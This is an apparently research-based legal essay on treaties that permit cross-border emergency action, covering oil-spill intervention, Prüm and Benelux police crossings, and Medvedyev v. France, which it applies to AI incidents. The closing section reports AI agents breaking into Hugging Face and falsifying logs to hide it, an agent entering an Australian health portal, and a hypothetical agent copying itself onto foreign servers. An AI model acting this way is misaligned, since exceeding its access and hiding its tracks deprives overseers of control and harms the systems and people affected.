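German police may chase a robber into Belgium, but this right of pursuit does not let them cross the border when a lorry carrying chlorine overturns on the Belgian side and there is no suspect to chase. The agreements on drugs and weapons also require officers to suspect a ship of wrongdoing. A few treaties let a state act because of a danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The oldest deals with oil spills at sea, and two later ones let police cross a land border in an emergency.

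### The Torrey Canyon and the 1969 convention

In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The wreck lay outside Britain's territorial sea, which was then three nautical miles wide, so the ship was still under Liberia's authority. Salvage crews failed to refloat the tanker, and it began to break up. The British government then sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil.

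No treaty allowed Britain to destroy a foreign ship on the high seas. The right of visit didn't apply, since nobody suspected the crew of piracy or slave trading. Britain could have pleaded necessity, a rule that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent peril. But a government that relies on necessity finds out only after it has acted whether other states accept the plea.

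In Brussels on 29 November 1969, governments created a right to act by adopting the International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas in Cases of Oil Pollution Casualties (the Intervention Convention). It took effect on 6 May 1975, according to a summary by the shipping agency IMO. The ports association IAPH notes that a later protocol extended the convention to substances other than oil.

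### When a coastal state may act

Under Article I, a coastal state may take "such measures on the high seas as may be necessary" to prevent, reduce or eliminate a danger from oil pollution. It must meet several conditions:

- There has been a maritime casualty. This can be a collision, a stranding or another event that has damaged the ship or its cargo, or threatens to do so imminently.
- The danger is to the state's own coastline or related interests, which include fishing, tourism, public health and wildlife.
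- The danger is both grave and imminent.
- It is reasonable to expect major harmful consequences.

The convention applies only after a casualty, so a coastal state can't use it to drive away dangerous ships, such as a rusty tanker with a terrible safety record. It also can't use the convention against a captain who routinely washes out his tanks at sea, because that isn't a casualty.

The convention also excludes warships and other state ships on non-commercial service, much as the US weapons agreements exclude government transport. And it doesn't cover installations that explore or exploit the seabed, so a coastal state can't rely on it to deal with a blowout on a foreign drilling platform.

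A flag state that joins the convention gives standing authorization for measures against its ships. The coastal state doesn't have to ask permission, but it normally has to consult.

### Consultation and extreme urgency

Suppose a Panamanian tanker's engine fails and one of its tanks cracks 40 nautical miles off Ireland. Both countries are parties to the convention. The tanker is drifting towards land at 2 knots, so Ireland has about 20 hours before it reaches the coast.

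Article III requires Ireland to consult the other states affected, particularly Panama, before acting. It must also notify the people and companies it knows to have an interest, such as the owners of the ship and the oil, and take account of their views. Panama can object to Ireland's plan or propose a different one, but it has no veto, so the convention needs no rule on what happens if Panama doesn't reply.

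Ireland may also consult independent experts, but it doesn't have to. The IMO keeps a list of experts nominated by governments, and a state that uses them pays them. A salvage expert could tell Irish officials whether a tow is realistic, and the advice would be useful evidence if somebody later challenged the decision.

Suppose a gale arrives after six hours and the tanker starts drifting at 5 knots. By then it has covered 12 miles, and it will cover the other 28 in just over five and a half hours. In cases of "extreme urgency", Article III lets a state act at once, without consulting anyone or "without continuing consultations already begun". Ireland decides for itself whether the case is that urgent, and Panama can only dispute the decision later.

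Even then, Ireland must do its best to avoid risking lives and must help anyone in distress. It must also promptly tell Panama, the companies concerned and the head of the IMO what it has done.

### Proportionality and compensation

Under Article V, Ireland's measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage. They may not go beyond what is reasonably necessary, and must stop as soon as they have achieved their purpose. Anyone judging proportionality must consider how much damage is likely if Ireland does nothing, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they would cause.

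A rough calculation shows how these factors interact, although the convention contains no formula for weighing them. If there is a 50 percent chance that the tanker will reach the coast and do €400 million of damage, the expected loss is €200 million.

| Measure | Chance of preventing the damage | Expected saving | Damage or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow the tanker away | 50% | €100 million | €2 million |
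| Bomb it and burn the oil | 60% | €120 million | €90 million |

On these invented figures, bombing is worthwhile if there is no other option, but it is hard to justify while a tug is available. Bombing would save, on average, only €20 million more than a tow, and it would destroy a ship and cargo worth €90 million. Real officials would have much less reliable numbers, and not every kind of damage has an obvious price.

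If Ireland does more than is necessary, Article VI requires it to pay for the damage caused by the excess. If Ireland bombed the tanker when a tow would have been enough, the owner would have a strong claim for the ship. If bombing was necessary, Article VI gives the owner nothing, even if the accident was nobody's fault. An innocent shipowner does better under the SUA Protocol, which requires compensation for an unfounded boarding even when the suspicion was reasonable. The difference makes some sense, because a crippled tanker is dangerous even if its owner is blameless, whereas a freighter carrying dairy pumps posed no threat.

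The consequences of an honest mistake are less clear. Suppose Ireland bombs the tanker and then learns that most of its tanks were empty. Article V refers to the probability of damage, which suggests that arbitrators should judge Ireland by what it could have known at the time, but Article VI doesn't settle the point.

If negotiations fail, Article VIII at least lets any state concerned take the dispute to conciliation and then to independent arbitrators. Ireland couldn't refuse on the ground that the owner should first have sued in the Irish courts. The owner still needs a government to bring the case, but independent arbitration is much better than having to claim from the agency that did the damage, as an owner must under several of the US boarding agreements.

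### Little evidence of use

Documented cases of a government relying on the Intervention Convention are hard to find. States must notify the IMO of the measures they take, so the agency should know how often this has happened, but the convention doesn't require anyone to publish the notices.

The convention may be used infrequently partly because territorial seas have grown. The reef that wrecked the Torrey Canyon is about seven miles from the Isles of Scilly, so a tanker that hit it today would be in British waters, where Britain could act without the convention. The convention may also work mainly as a threat. An owner who knows that a government may lawfully destroy his ship has a good reason to accept a tug quickly. This is plausible, but about as hard to test as the claims that the weapons agreements deter smugglers.

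### Crossing a land border under Article 25 of Prüm

Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain signed a police cooperation convention in the German town of Prüm on 27 May 2005. Much of the Council of the European Union's English translation, *Prüm Convention* (2005), concerns the exchange of DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle records, but Article 25 lets police enter a neighbouring country without its prior consent to protect people from imminent danger.

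Suppose the chlorine lorry overturns 2 kilometres inside Belgium, next to a school. A German patrol is three minutes away, and the nearest Belgian patrol needs twenty. The Germans may cross if there is a risk that the danger will materialize before the Belgians arrive, as there is here. The danger must be to people's physical safety, so a fire that threatens only an empty warehouse isn't enough.

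The officers may take "any provisional measures necessary" to avert the danger, as long as they stay close to the border and comply with Belgian law. The article doesn't list these measures or specify a distance in kilometres. The patrol could surely evacuate the school and close the road. It could not search the haulage company's offices for maintenance records, because that would help an investigation but wouldn't protect the children from the gas.

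Unlike the Schengen rules on pursuit, Article 25 does not ban entering homes. If Belgian police could lawfully break down a door to rescue a family, the German officers presumably could too.

The patrol might need somebody who understands chlorine. The convention's article on joint operations uses "officers" to include other officials, so a government chemist might qualify under Article 25. The article has no provision for civilian experts, so an engineer from the company that owns the lorry would not qualify unless a government had made the engineer an official.

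### Who must know, and when the officers must leave

The German officers must notify Belgium without delay, but they don't have to do so before they cross. Belgium must then, without delay, confirm receipt, take the necessary measures and take charge of the operation. Until it does, the officers must follow any Belgian instructions.

The parties agree separately on which authorities to notify. Austria named its General Directorate for Public Security, according to declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. A single national office is easy for foreign police to remember, but its staff still have to pass the message to a local patrol.

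The German patrol may operate in Belgium "only until the host State has taken the necessary protective measures". No fixed time limit applies, and the patrol keeps its authority if Belgium doesn't answer the telephone. Under the Schengen rule on surveillance, by contrast, detectives must stop after five hours without authorization. The rules seem to differ because people may die if a rescue stops before anyone takes over, whereas the police may lose a suspect if surveillance stops. Even if Belgium never answers, the patrol may do only what is necessary to avert the danger, so it must stop once the gas has dispersed.

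Belgium also "shall assume responsibility" for what the German officers do, even though it never invited them. But Article 30 of the Prüm Convention applies the Schengen rule on compensation, so Belgium pays the victims of any damage and Germany reimburses Belgium. Article 31 likewise follows the Schengen rule on crimes by or against visiting officers.

### Why the EU did not take over Article 25

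The Prüm governments wanted their convention to become EU law. Article 1 committed them to launching an initiative for this within three years of the convention taking effect. In 2008 the EU adopted a decision that took over much of the convention, including data exchange and joint patrols, but left out Article 25.

An official explanation for this is hard to find, so any account of the reasons is partly guesswork. The most likely reason is that Article 25 required more of governments than the other policing provisions did. In a joint patrol, the host chooses to give foreign officers powers, which they use under its guidance and normally with its own officers present. Under Article 25, foreign officers decide for themselves that the situation is urgent, and the host may learn about it only after they have entered the country.

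Seven governments had volunteered to accept that, but the EU decision required all 27 member states to agree, so any one of them could block the article. The 27 included Britain and Ireland, neither of which had accepted the Schengen rules on pursuit. Britain's land borders with other member states were in Northern Ireland and Gibraltar, where the arrival of uninvited foreign police would have been particularly sensitive. An objection is therefore plausible, but this doesn't prove that either government made one.

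The EU decision left the article out, but states that had joined the Prüm Convention could still rely on it among themselves. Reports of any state doing so are also hard to find.

### The Benelux police treaty

Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands went further in a treaty they signed on 23 July 2018 (Benelux Unie, *Verdrag inzake politiesamenwerking*, 2018). The Netherlands did not ratify it until August 2023, so it took effect only on 1 October 2023 (Verdragenbank, *Agreement on police cooperation*).

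Article 19 lets officers begin to act in a neighbour's border region without a prior request. It covers acute danger to people, health or property, so the burning warehouse that didn't qualify under Prüm could qualify here. It also covers action to prevent a serious disturbance of public order. In both cases, the host's own officers must be unable to arrive in time. An annex defines the border region, so patrols don't have to interpret "close to the border" themselves.

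The officers must report the crossing to the host's police as they cross. The host must confirm the report without delay and tell the officers anything they need to know to avoid disrupting its own operations. For instance, a Dutch patrol might be about to drive with its siren on into a street where Belgian detectives are watching a house.

Officers who are already in the country don't have to be near the border to help. If a Dutch policewoman is on a training course in the middle of Luxembourg and a building catches fire, she can help under the same conditions, as long as she reports it immediately.

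### What Benelux officers may do

Article 38 allows officers to take urgent provisional measures. They must respect the host's law, and they may never do anything they couldn't do in comparable circumstances at home. A Dutch officer in Belgium is therefore limited by both countries' laws. The commentary in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2021), Luxembourg's bill to approve the treaty, explains that without a similar rule in Article 35, officers could acquire powers abroad that they had never been trained to use.

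The treaty has an odd gap in its public order powers. Article 19 lets officers cross the border to prevent a serious disturbance, but Article 38 gives them powers only against danger to people, health or property. The treaty's separate lists of powers to hold people, check identities and control crowds don't apply to officers acting under Article 19. A Dutch patrol could thus lawfully arrive at a Belgian football riot but have no specific power under the treaty to stop people from blocking the road. It could still act as soon as somebody was in danger, which might happen quickly at a riot.

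The host's own law can fill this gap. Luxembourg's bill would treat visiting officers as equivalent to certain grades of Luxembourg police when they help keep public order, but they still could not use powers they lack at home.

Officers may use reasonable force to do their job, but may fire a gun only when they immediately need to defend themselves or someone else. They may normally carry only weapons that the host's police may also carry. The treaty makes a sensible exception for other weapons that they can't safely leave behind. For example, a patrol with a submachine gun in the car can respond to an emergency across the border without abandoning the gun at the roadside, but may not use it there.

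Visiting officers must obey the host state's instructions and stop as soon as its police tell them to. The treaty doesn't require the police to give a reason. In a written answer published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, ministers confirmed that this power to give instructions or ask for an end to the operation applies to Article 19.

Who pays for damage depends on whether the host asked for help. If Dutch officers cross into Belgium on their own initiative and damage a house, the Netherlands ends up paying, as it would under the Schengen rule. If Belgium requested them, Belgium bears the cost and can seek reimbursement only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. A Dutch commander therefore has a financial reason to get a request before crossing, if there is time.

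The treaty is stricter about special units, which may help a neighbour in a crisis only when the neighbour asks. According to the Luxembourg commentary, the Dutch units include parts of the armed forces, and a government might well hesitate to let foreign soldiers decide when they are needed.

Ordinary police, by contrast, gained more freedom to pursue suspects and respond to emergencies. Article 21 does not restrict pursuit to listed offences or limit its distance or duration, and it allows pursuit by water and air. The three governments thus removed by treaty many of the restrictions that EU ministers could only recommend removing in 2022, but kept the five-hour limit on urgent surveillance.

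### Reported use

There is more evidence of preparation than of use. A memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, describes a smartphone app for officers who act across the borders, which should help those who can't remember the rules. According to Benelux Unie's short guide, *Le nouveau traité de police Benelux*, the treaty extends officers' ability to act on their own initiative, but the guide doesn't describe anything that has happened under the treaty.

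Reports of officers relying on Article 19 in particular emergencies are hard to find. The article has been in force only since October 2023, and lawyers may pay little attention when a patrol pulls someone out of a burning car 500 metres inside Belgium. Figures on its use should exist, because Article 46 requires the visiting force to report to the host after every operation. The Dutch parliament may eventually see some of them, since the draft approval act reproduced in Raad van State's *Goedkeurings- en uitvoeringswet Benelux-politieverdrag* requires the government to report to parliament on how effective the treaty has been in practice.

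## What a state's consent means for the people on board

Agreements on boarding and pursuit mainly settle questions between governments. If Guyana has agreed that US officers may board its ships, it can't complain afterwards that a boarding violated its sovereignty. But the sailors never agreed to the boarding, and any who are locked up can ask a court what law allowed it. European and American courts answer that question very differently.

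The leading European judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Medvedyev et autres c. France* (2010), which concerns the Winner, the ship that Cambodia allowed France to stop in June 2002.

### Thirteen days at sea

French drug police suspected that the Winner would transfer drugs to speedboats off the Canary Islands. On 7 June the French embassy in Phnom Penh asked Cambodia for permission to intercept the ship, and the foreign ministry agreed the same day. A French frigate left Brest at once with naval commandos aboard and found the ship off Cape Verde early on 13 June.

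The Winner was flying no flag, and its crew ignored the frigate's radio calls. They steered a dangerous course while throwing packages overboard, one of which contained about 100 kilograms of cocaine. Warning shots had no effect, so the frigate fired at the ship, and the crew then agreed to stop. During the boarding, a commando fired a warning shot at the floor. The bullet ricocheted into a crew member, who died in a Dakar hospital a week later.

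The ship was in such poor repair that it could do no more than 5 knots. A tug towed it to Brest while French forces held the crew under guard. The men arrived on 26 June, thirteen days after the boarding, and saw investigating judges later that day.

The French courts rejected the crew's complaints, partly because Cambodia had authorized the operation "expressly and without restriction". Nine of the men, from Ukraine, Romania, Greece and Chile, took their case to the European court. In 2005 a French criminal court convicted three of the nine and acquitted the other six.

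### Why Cambodia's note did not cover the crew

The European judges agreed unanimously that the men had been within France's jurisdiction, because French forces had full and exclusive control of the ship. France therefore owed them the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, even though they were thousands of kilometres away. Article 5 lets a state detain a suspect to bring him before a court, but only under a procedure laid down by law. The law must be clear enough for a person to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what might happen to him.

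France argued that the men had not lost their liberty, since a sailor at sea can't leave the ship anyway. The court disagreed, because the commandos had confined the men to their cabins and French forces had decided where the ship would go.

France also offered several legal grounds for the operation, but none of them applied. Article 108 of the law of the sea convention lets a state ask for help with ships flying its own flag, and the Winner wasn't French. France also relied on the right to board a stateless ship, but it knew the Winner was Cambodian and had asked Cambodia for permission six days before the boarding for that reason. The French statute on drug smuggling at sea covered ships from consenting flag states only if those states belonged to the 1988 drug convention, and Cambodia did not.

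The remaining possible legal basis for the detention was Cambodia's diplomatic note. The court accepted that such a note can create international law much as a treaty does, and that this one gave France permission to intercept the ship. But the note authorized action against "the ship Winner" and did not mention detaining the crew or taking them to France. The court held, by ten votes to seven, that the detention was unlawful because it had no sufficiently clear legal basis.

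The crew also could not have foreseen that France might detain them, because France had no treaty with Cambodia on drug patrols and no established practice of stopping Cambodian ships. Anyone smuggling cocaine presumably knows it is a crime, but the court distinguished that from knowing the law under which a foreign navy may act. If knowing about the crime were enough, governments would never need to write rules on detaining suspects.

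France lost before a smaller panel of the court in July 2008. That September it obtained a second note, in which Cambodia confirmed that the original permission had covered "all the members of its crew". The court did not consider the note decisive, because it came more than six years after the events.

The second note shows how consent between states differs from consent as a legal basis for detention. Cambodia could clarify what it had permitted and decline to complain, but it could not retroactively give the sailors clear law in 2002. Denmark's declaration on the SUA Protocol makes a similar distinction.

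### Two dissents

In *Case of Medvedyev and Others v. France*, seven of the seventeen judges thought the detention was lawful (Costa, Casadevall and colleagues, 2010). They considered it illogical to read the diplomatic note as excluding control of the crew, because nobody can separate a crew from its ship during a boarding on the high seas. They also argued that diplomatic notes have to be confidential to be effective, so the usual requirement that people can find and read the law doesn't suit them. In their view, the crew's attempt to escape showed that at least its leaders knew what they were risking.

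Their reading of the note is persuasive, because Cambodia can hardly have expected the commandos to seize a cocaine ship and leave the crew free to retake it. The argument about secrecy is weaker, because a detainee can't check whether the officers have exceeded their authority if the only document that grants it is secret. The argument about what the crew knew is also weak when applied to the six applicants whom a French court later acquitted.

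A different group of eight judges dissented on whether France had brought the men before a judge quickly enough. The majority of nine accepted the delay because of the distance, the weather and the state of the ship. The eight replied that France had not shown that it had even considered a faster option. They said it could have put a judge on the frigate or moved the crew to a naval vessel, since the frigate had needed only six days to reach the Winner from Brest. It could also have flown the men to France, as it had done with pirates.

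The eight contrasted this with Rigopoulos, an earlier case in which the court accepted a sixteen-day delay. Spain had stopped a Panamanian ship on the high seas, and a Spanish investigating court supervised the case from the day of the boarding. The crew learned of their rights the next day, and within two days the Spanish court ordered their detention. A judge on land can evidently supervise a detention while the ship is still far from port.

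Only two of the seventeen judges, Nicolas Bratza and Christos Rozakis, were in the majority on both questions.

### Consent under American law

In the United States, the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act makes it a crime to carry drugs for distribution on certain foreign and stateless ships, even far from American waters. The Federal Public Defender's *Jhon Henry Alvarado-Valencia v. United States of America* (2025), an appendix to a Supreme Court petition, reprints the statute. The Act covers a foreign ship if the flag state "has consented or waived objection to the enforcement of United States law". It also covers a ship in a foreign state's territorial waters if that state consents.

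The foreign government can give its consent by radio or telephone. In court, a certificate from the Secretary of State, or from someone the secretary designates, proves the consent "conclusively".

If the US Coast Guard had stopped the Winner with the same note from Cambodia, an American official could have certified that Cambodia consented to the enforcement of US law. The crew's lawyers could have pointed out that the note mentioned only the ship, but this probably wouldn't have helped, because judges must treat such certificates as conclusive.

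The crew also could not have argued that the boarding or detention broke international law. Under the act, only a foreign government may make that claim, and even a proven breach does not deprive the American court of jurisdiction. If US officers exceed a flag state's permission, that state can protest, but the sailors can't use the breach as a defence. They can still make arguments under the US Constitution, although the courts have rejected many of those too.

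The act also defines stateless ships broadly, and the United States needs nobody's consent to enforce its law against them. A ship is stateless if its captain claims no nationality when an American officer asks, or claims one that the country concerned does not "affirmatively and unequivocally" confirm. Because France knew where the Winner was registered, the European court rejected its claim that the ship was stateless. An American court might have accepted that claim if the captain had refused to answer a question about the ship's nationality.

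Under this definition, an uncertain reply from the flag state can expose the crew to prosecution. In a case that reached the Eleventh Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, a captain said his boat was Ecuadorian, but Ecuador could neither confirm nor deny it. The Coast Guard found 706 kilograms of cocaine in a hidden compartment, and the trial court refused to dismiss the charges. A crew can therefore lose the protection of its flag merely because an official needs more time to check a register.

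### Challenges in 2025 and 2026

The leading recent case is United States v. Alfonso, which the same appeals court decided in 2024. The US Constitution lets Congress punish "felonies committed on the high seas", and the defendants argued that the high seas do not include another country's exclusive economic zone. The court held that international law does not limit Congress's power under that clause, and that the zone counts as high seas for this purpose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2025.

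In September 2025 the appeals court applied Alfonso to six men whom the Coast Guard had caught in Mexico's economic zone with about 1,121 kilograms of cocaine. The men also objected that their crime had no connection with the United States, but the court's precedents required none. Five received 75 months in prison and the boat's operator received 85. One of the men, Alvarado-Valencia, took his case to the Supreme Court that November.

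In Alfonso, the captain had claimed no nationality for the boat, so the prosecution did not depend on any flag state's consent. But the court's reasoning affects cases that do depend on consent. If international law doesn't limit Congress here, a flag state's consent matters in an American court only because Congress chose to require it.

Other defendants have also failed with similar arguments. The *Valencia Gamboa Cert. Petition* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the United States may prosecute foreigners for "wholly foreign crimes". It argued that the question deserved review even if the appeals courts did not disagree. *High Seas Drug Enforcement Constitutional, 11th Circ. Says* (Bolado, April 2026) reported that the Eleventh Circuit had rejected another constitutional challenge, by three men picked up off the Dominican Republic.

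Some defendants have challenged the jurisdiction rules more directly. In a June 2025 case before the Eleventh Circuit, a defendant named Mendez argued that the act defines stateless ships too broadly. He relied on a decision that another appeals court had since withdrawn.

A dispute over whether a judge or a jury decides jurisdiction could matter more for certificates. The act leaves the question to the trial judge, but in *United States v. Miguel Orr, et al* (District Court of the Virgin Islands, 2026), the defendants argued that jurisdiction was part of the crime and that a jury had to decide it. Appeals courts are split on this issue. The prosecutors wanted to use an official certification as evidence and to have the judge settle jurisdiction before trial. If courts generally accepted the defendants' view, a certificate might no longer be enough, and the defence could demand to question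 the person who signed it.

### What an advance agreement should specify

The European court recommended that states outside the main conventions make bilateral or multilateral agreements. Its judgment suggests that if officers may have to detain anyone, the agreement should expressly give them that power and identify the law that governs the detention. It should also name a court to review the detention and set a deadline for the review.

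This is especially important for deemed authorization. Cambodia could have covered the crew by adding a few words to its note. When a flag state doesn't answer, there is no note, so the treaty has to grant every power the officers will need.

The 1988 drug convention is too vague to establish whether a flag state's consent allows the crew to be confined. It lets the flag state authorize "appropriate action" against people on board. A French appeals court thought this included confinement, but the European Court of Human Rights described the wording as vague.

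The Council of Europe's 1995 agreement on drug smuggling by sea is much better. Once the flag state has authorized an operation, the boarding state's law governs all of it. Officers may take control of everyone on board and require them to go to the boarding state's territory, and they may arrest people if the evidence would justify an arrest under that state's law. The articles on enforcement don't name a reviewing court, but a detainee can at least tell from the choice of law where to look for one. France had not signed the agreement at the time of the judgment, and only thirteen states had ratified it.

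The US agreements with Guyana on drugs and with Mongolia on weapons expressly let officers hold the crew until the flag state sends instructions. Such a clause would have filled the most obvious gap in Cambodia's note. But neither agreement sets a deadline in hours for those instructions or names a court to review the detention in the meantime. The French rules on holding a foreign suspect after a Schengen pursuit do set a limit in hours.

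The SUA Protocol and the weapons agreement with the Marshall Islands provide even less, since neither itself gives officers a power to detain. The agreement with Croatia has a claims clause, quoted in *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations*, that lets people harmed in a boarding, or their families, claim from either the boarding state or the flag state. This could bring compensation for a death like the one on the Winner, but it doesn't give a sailor locked in his cabin access to a judge who can order his release.

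These omissions cause the United States little trouble in its own courts, but they could matter more to the European countries that lend ships to the American-led drug patrols. If a Dutch crew took full control of a suspect boat and held the people aboard, the detainees could argue that they were within the Netherlands' jurisdiction, as the Winner's crew were within France's. The Dutch government would therefore have good reason to want a clearer detention clause than the United States needs.

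## What an AI emergency would require of advance consent

Advance consent would matter for AI in one kind of emergency, where an AI system is causing serious harm from computers in another state, or spreading through them, and someone has to isolate or stop it there. There may have been no crime, so the case can resemble a drifting oil tanker more than a boat carrying cocaine. But most ways to stop such a system don't involve foreign enforcement.

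### Who can stop the system

Suppose a Canadian company loses control of an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own. The agent installs itself on rented servers in a data centre near Frankfurt and starts disrupting hospitals in Canada.

The German authorities can order the data centre to disconnect the servers without an agreement on foreign enforcement. Even if Canada requested the order and supplied all the evidence, Germany would be enforcing its own law on its own territory. Canada needs a contact in Germany who can be reached, and Germany needs a law that permits the order.

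Companies can also act. The Canadian developer can shut down machines it owns, including any in Germany, and the data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rental contract. Both must obey German law, but neither is exercising a foreign state's power. If the developer broke into someone else's servers to delete the agent, it would probably commit a crime in Germany.

Canadian officials could also disable the agent themselves, by flying to Frankfurt or working remotely from Ottawa. This is the only case in which a foreign state acts on German territory, so it is the only one that raises the question of Germany's consent to foreign enforcement.

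A government can blur these categories by ordering a company at home to do something abroad. American prosecutors once demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, and in 2018 Congress passed a law requiring American providers to hand over data wherever they store it. That settled the matter in American law, but Congress could not decide whether other states had to accept it. If Canada ordered a company at home to switch off its own server in Frankfurt, a similar question would arise, because the company would be carrying out Canada's decision.

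Whether the developer can solve the problem alone depends largely on where the AI model runs. If the agent relies on a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can stop it everywhere by cutting off access. The developer can't do this if the agent has its own copy of the model on other people's servers.

President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such a ban would keep more of those companies' machines within reach of American officials, but it wouldn't help against an AI system that had copied itself onto a foreign company's servers.

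Foreign action is therefore worth considering only when the developer can't stop the system, the host's authorities can't do so in time, and another government can. Canada might have engineers who could disable the agent in minutes, but they would first have to know which servers it was using.

### Remote action and sovereignty

Governments disagree about when remote action on a foreign computer violates sovereignty. Since 2018 the British government has held that no specific rule of sovereignty forbids such action, although other rules may, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. France took a stricter position in 2019, saying that an unauthorized intrusion into French systems, or one that produces effects on French territory, may breach its sovereignty.

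Canada might be able to disable the agent in Frankfurt without Germany's permission under the British view, but under the French view it would probably need that permission or have to plead necessity. The disagreement would matter much less if Germany had consented in advance.

Police have already acted on foreign computers without settling this question. In 2019 the French gendarmerie took control of a server in France that criminals were using to run Retadup, a malicious program that had infected more than 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. When infected computers contacted the server for instructions, the gendarmerie used it to send a command that made the program delete itself, including on computers abroad.

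No government seems to have publicly protested the Retadup operation. This is some evidence that states will tolerate a harmless clean-up, but it isn't consent. They might have reacted differently if the command had broken a hospital's computers.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Developers use the platform to share AI models and data. The dates show how long it took to work out who was responsible:

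- The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.
- OpenAI detected its agents' activity on 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a newsletter article.
- OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

No foreign state had to act to stop the agents. OpenAI was running the exercise, so it could have stopped them as soon as it noticed what they were doing. Hugging Face could block them from its own systems, although it did not control the computers they came from. Both companies are American, so if they had failed to act, US authorities would have been the obvious ones to step in.

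OpenAI identified the source of the attack a week after it ended. Until then, a foreign government with permission to intervene would not have known whose system to stop. Falsified logs could lengthen such a delay, since investigators use logs to trace attacks.

### The Australian health portal

The other case did cross a border. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. By comparison, a flag state has three working days to respond to a notice that one of its boats has seriously broken fishing rules.

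OpenAI, in the United States, could have stopped the agent, and the portal's operators in Australia could have cut off its access. Each would have been acting on its own systems, so neither country's officials needed to enter a network in the other. The problem was that Australia did not know anything had happened.

The 84 days alone don't show who was slow. OpenAI may have been unaware of its agent's actions for most of that time, and a duty to report known incidents would then have changed little. If the company knew earlier, such a duty could have saved weeks.

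Neither incident tested advance consent. In both, the company that ran the agents could switch them off, and the organization they broke into could shut them out. The delays came from failures to detect an incident, identify its source or tell the people affected. A case in which an agent kept running after its developer had tried to stop it would be much better evidence of whether governments need permission to act abroad.

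### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but said "AI".

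The channel came out of talks between Chinese and US trade teams in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The teams' leaders, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and held its first session. They are unusual choices to run an emergency channel because neither heads an agency that tests AI systems or responds to cyberattacks, but both have direct access to their presidents.

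Most progress since then has been in planning. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

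Trump and Xi met again that month in China, and on 20 November Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details. By then, the two governments had confirmed that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced anything that would let one of them act on computers in the other's territory. According to EconoTimes, Bessent's idea is for each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. If a Chinese company's agent got into an American power grid, Beijing could warn Washington. American officials would then deal with the affected computers in the United States, and the company or the Chinese authorities would deal with any in China.

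The warning also depends on the government knowing about the incident. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin's commentary on the September summit, points out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it neither requires them to tell a regulator nor sets a deadline for doing so.

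China's difficulty is different. Its government has broad power over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that responsibility for AI is divided among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the science ministry and others. An American official with an urgent warning would need one of these bodies to respond and get the rest to act.

Money may be a problem on the American side. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal body for testing AI at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one by British developers. An agency with so small a budget may struggle to keep enough experts on duty day and night to judge quickly whether an alert is serious.

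### Round-the-clock networks for cybercrime

Police have had emergency contacts for computer crime since the 1990s, when the G8 governments set up a network of offices that answer at any hour. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, made a similar network compulsory. Article 35 requires each party to name a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and can give immediate help with investigations.

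In the Frankfurt example, Canadian police could call the German contact point and ask it to have the data centre preserve records from the rented servers. Both countries are members, so the call would go to an office that handles such requests regularly. But the network is mainly for collecting evidence before somebody deletes it, and preserving the records wouldn't stop the agent. The Canadians would have to ask separately for the servers to be disconnected, and the answer would depend on German law.

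The convention is also about crime. Its contact points help investigate criminal offences and gather electronic evidence, and its main computer offences require intent. If the agent escaped by accident and nobody meant it to attack hospitals, there may be no offender. Police would probably treat the attack as a possible crime until they knew otherwise, so a first call should still be answered. A UN directory of national contact points, launched in 2024, may suit an accident better, because diplomats and technical experts can use it for serious computer incidents whether or not a crime is involved.

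The United States and Australia have joined the Budapest Convention, but China has not. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which also requires round-the-clock contact points, may eventually cover some of the countries outside the older one. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, where China signed and the United States did not. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

### What the existing agreements permit

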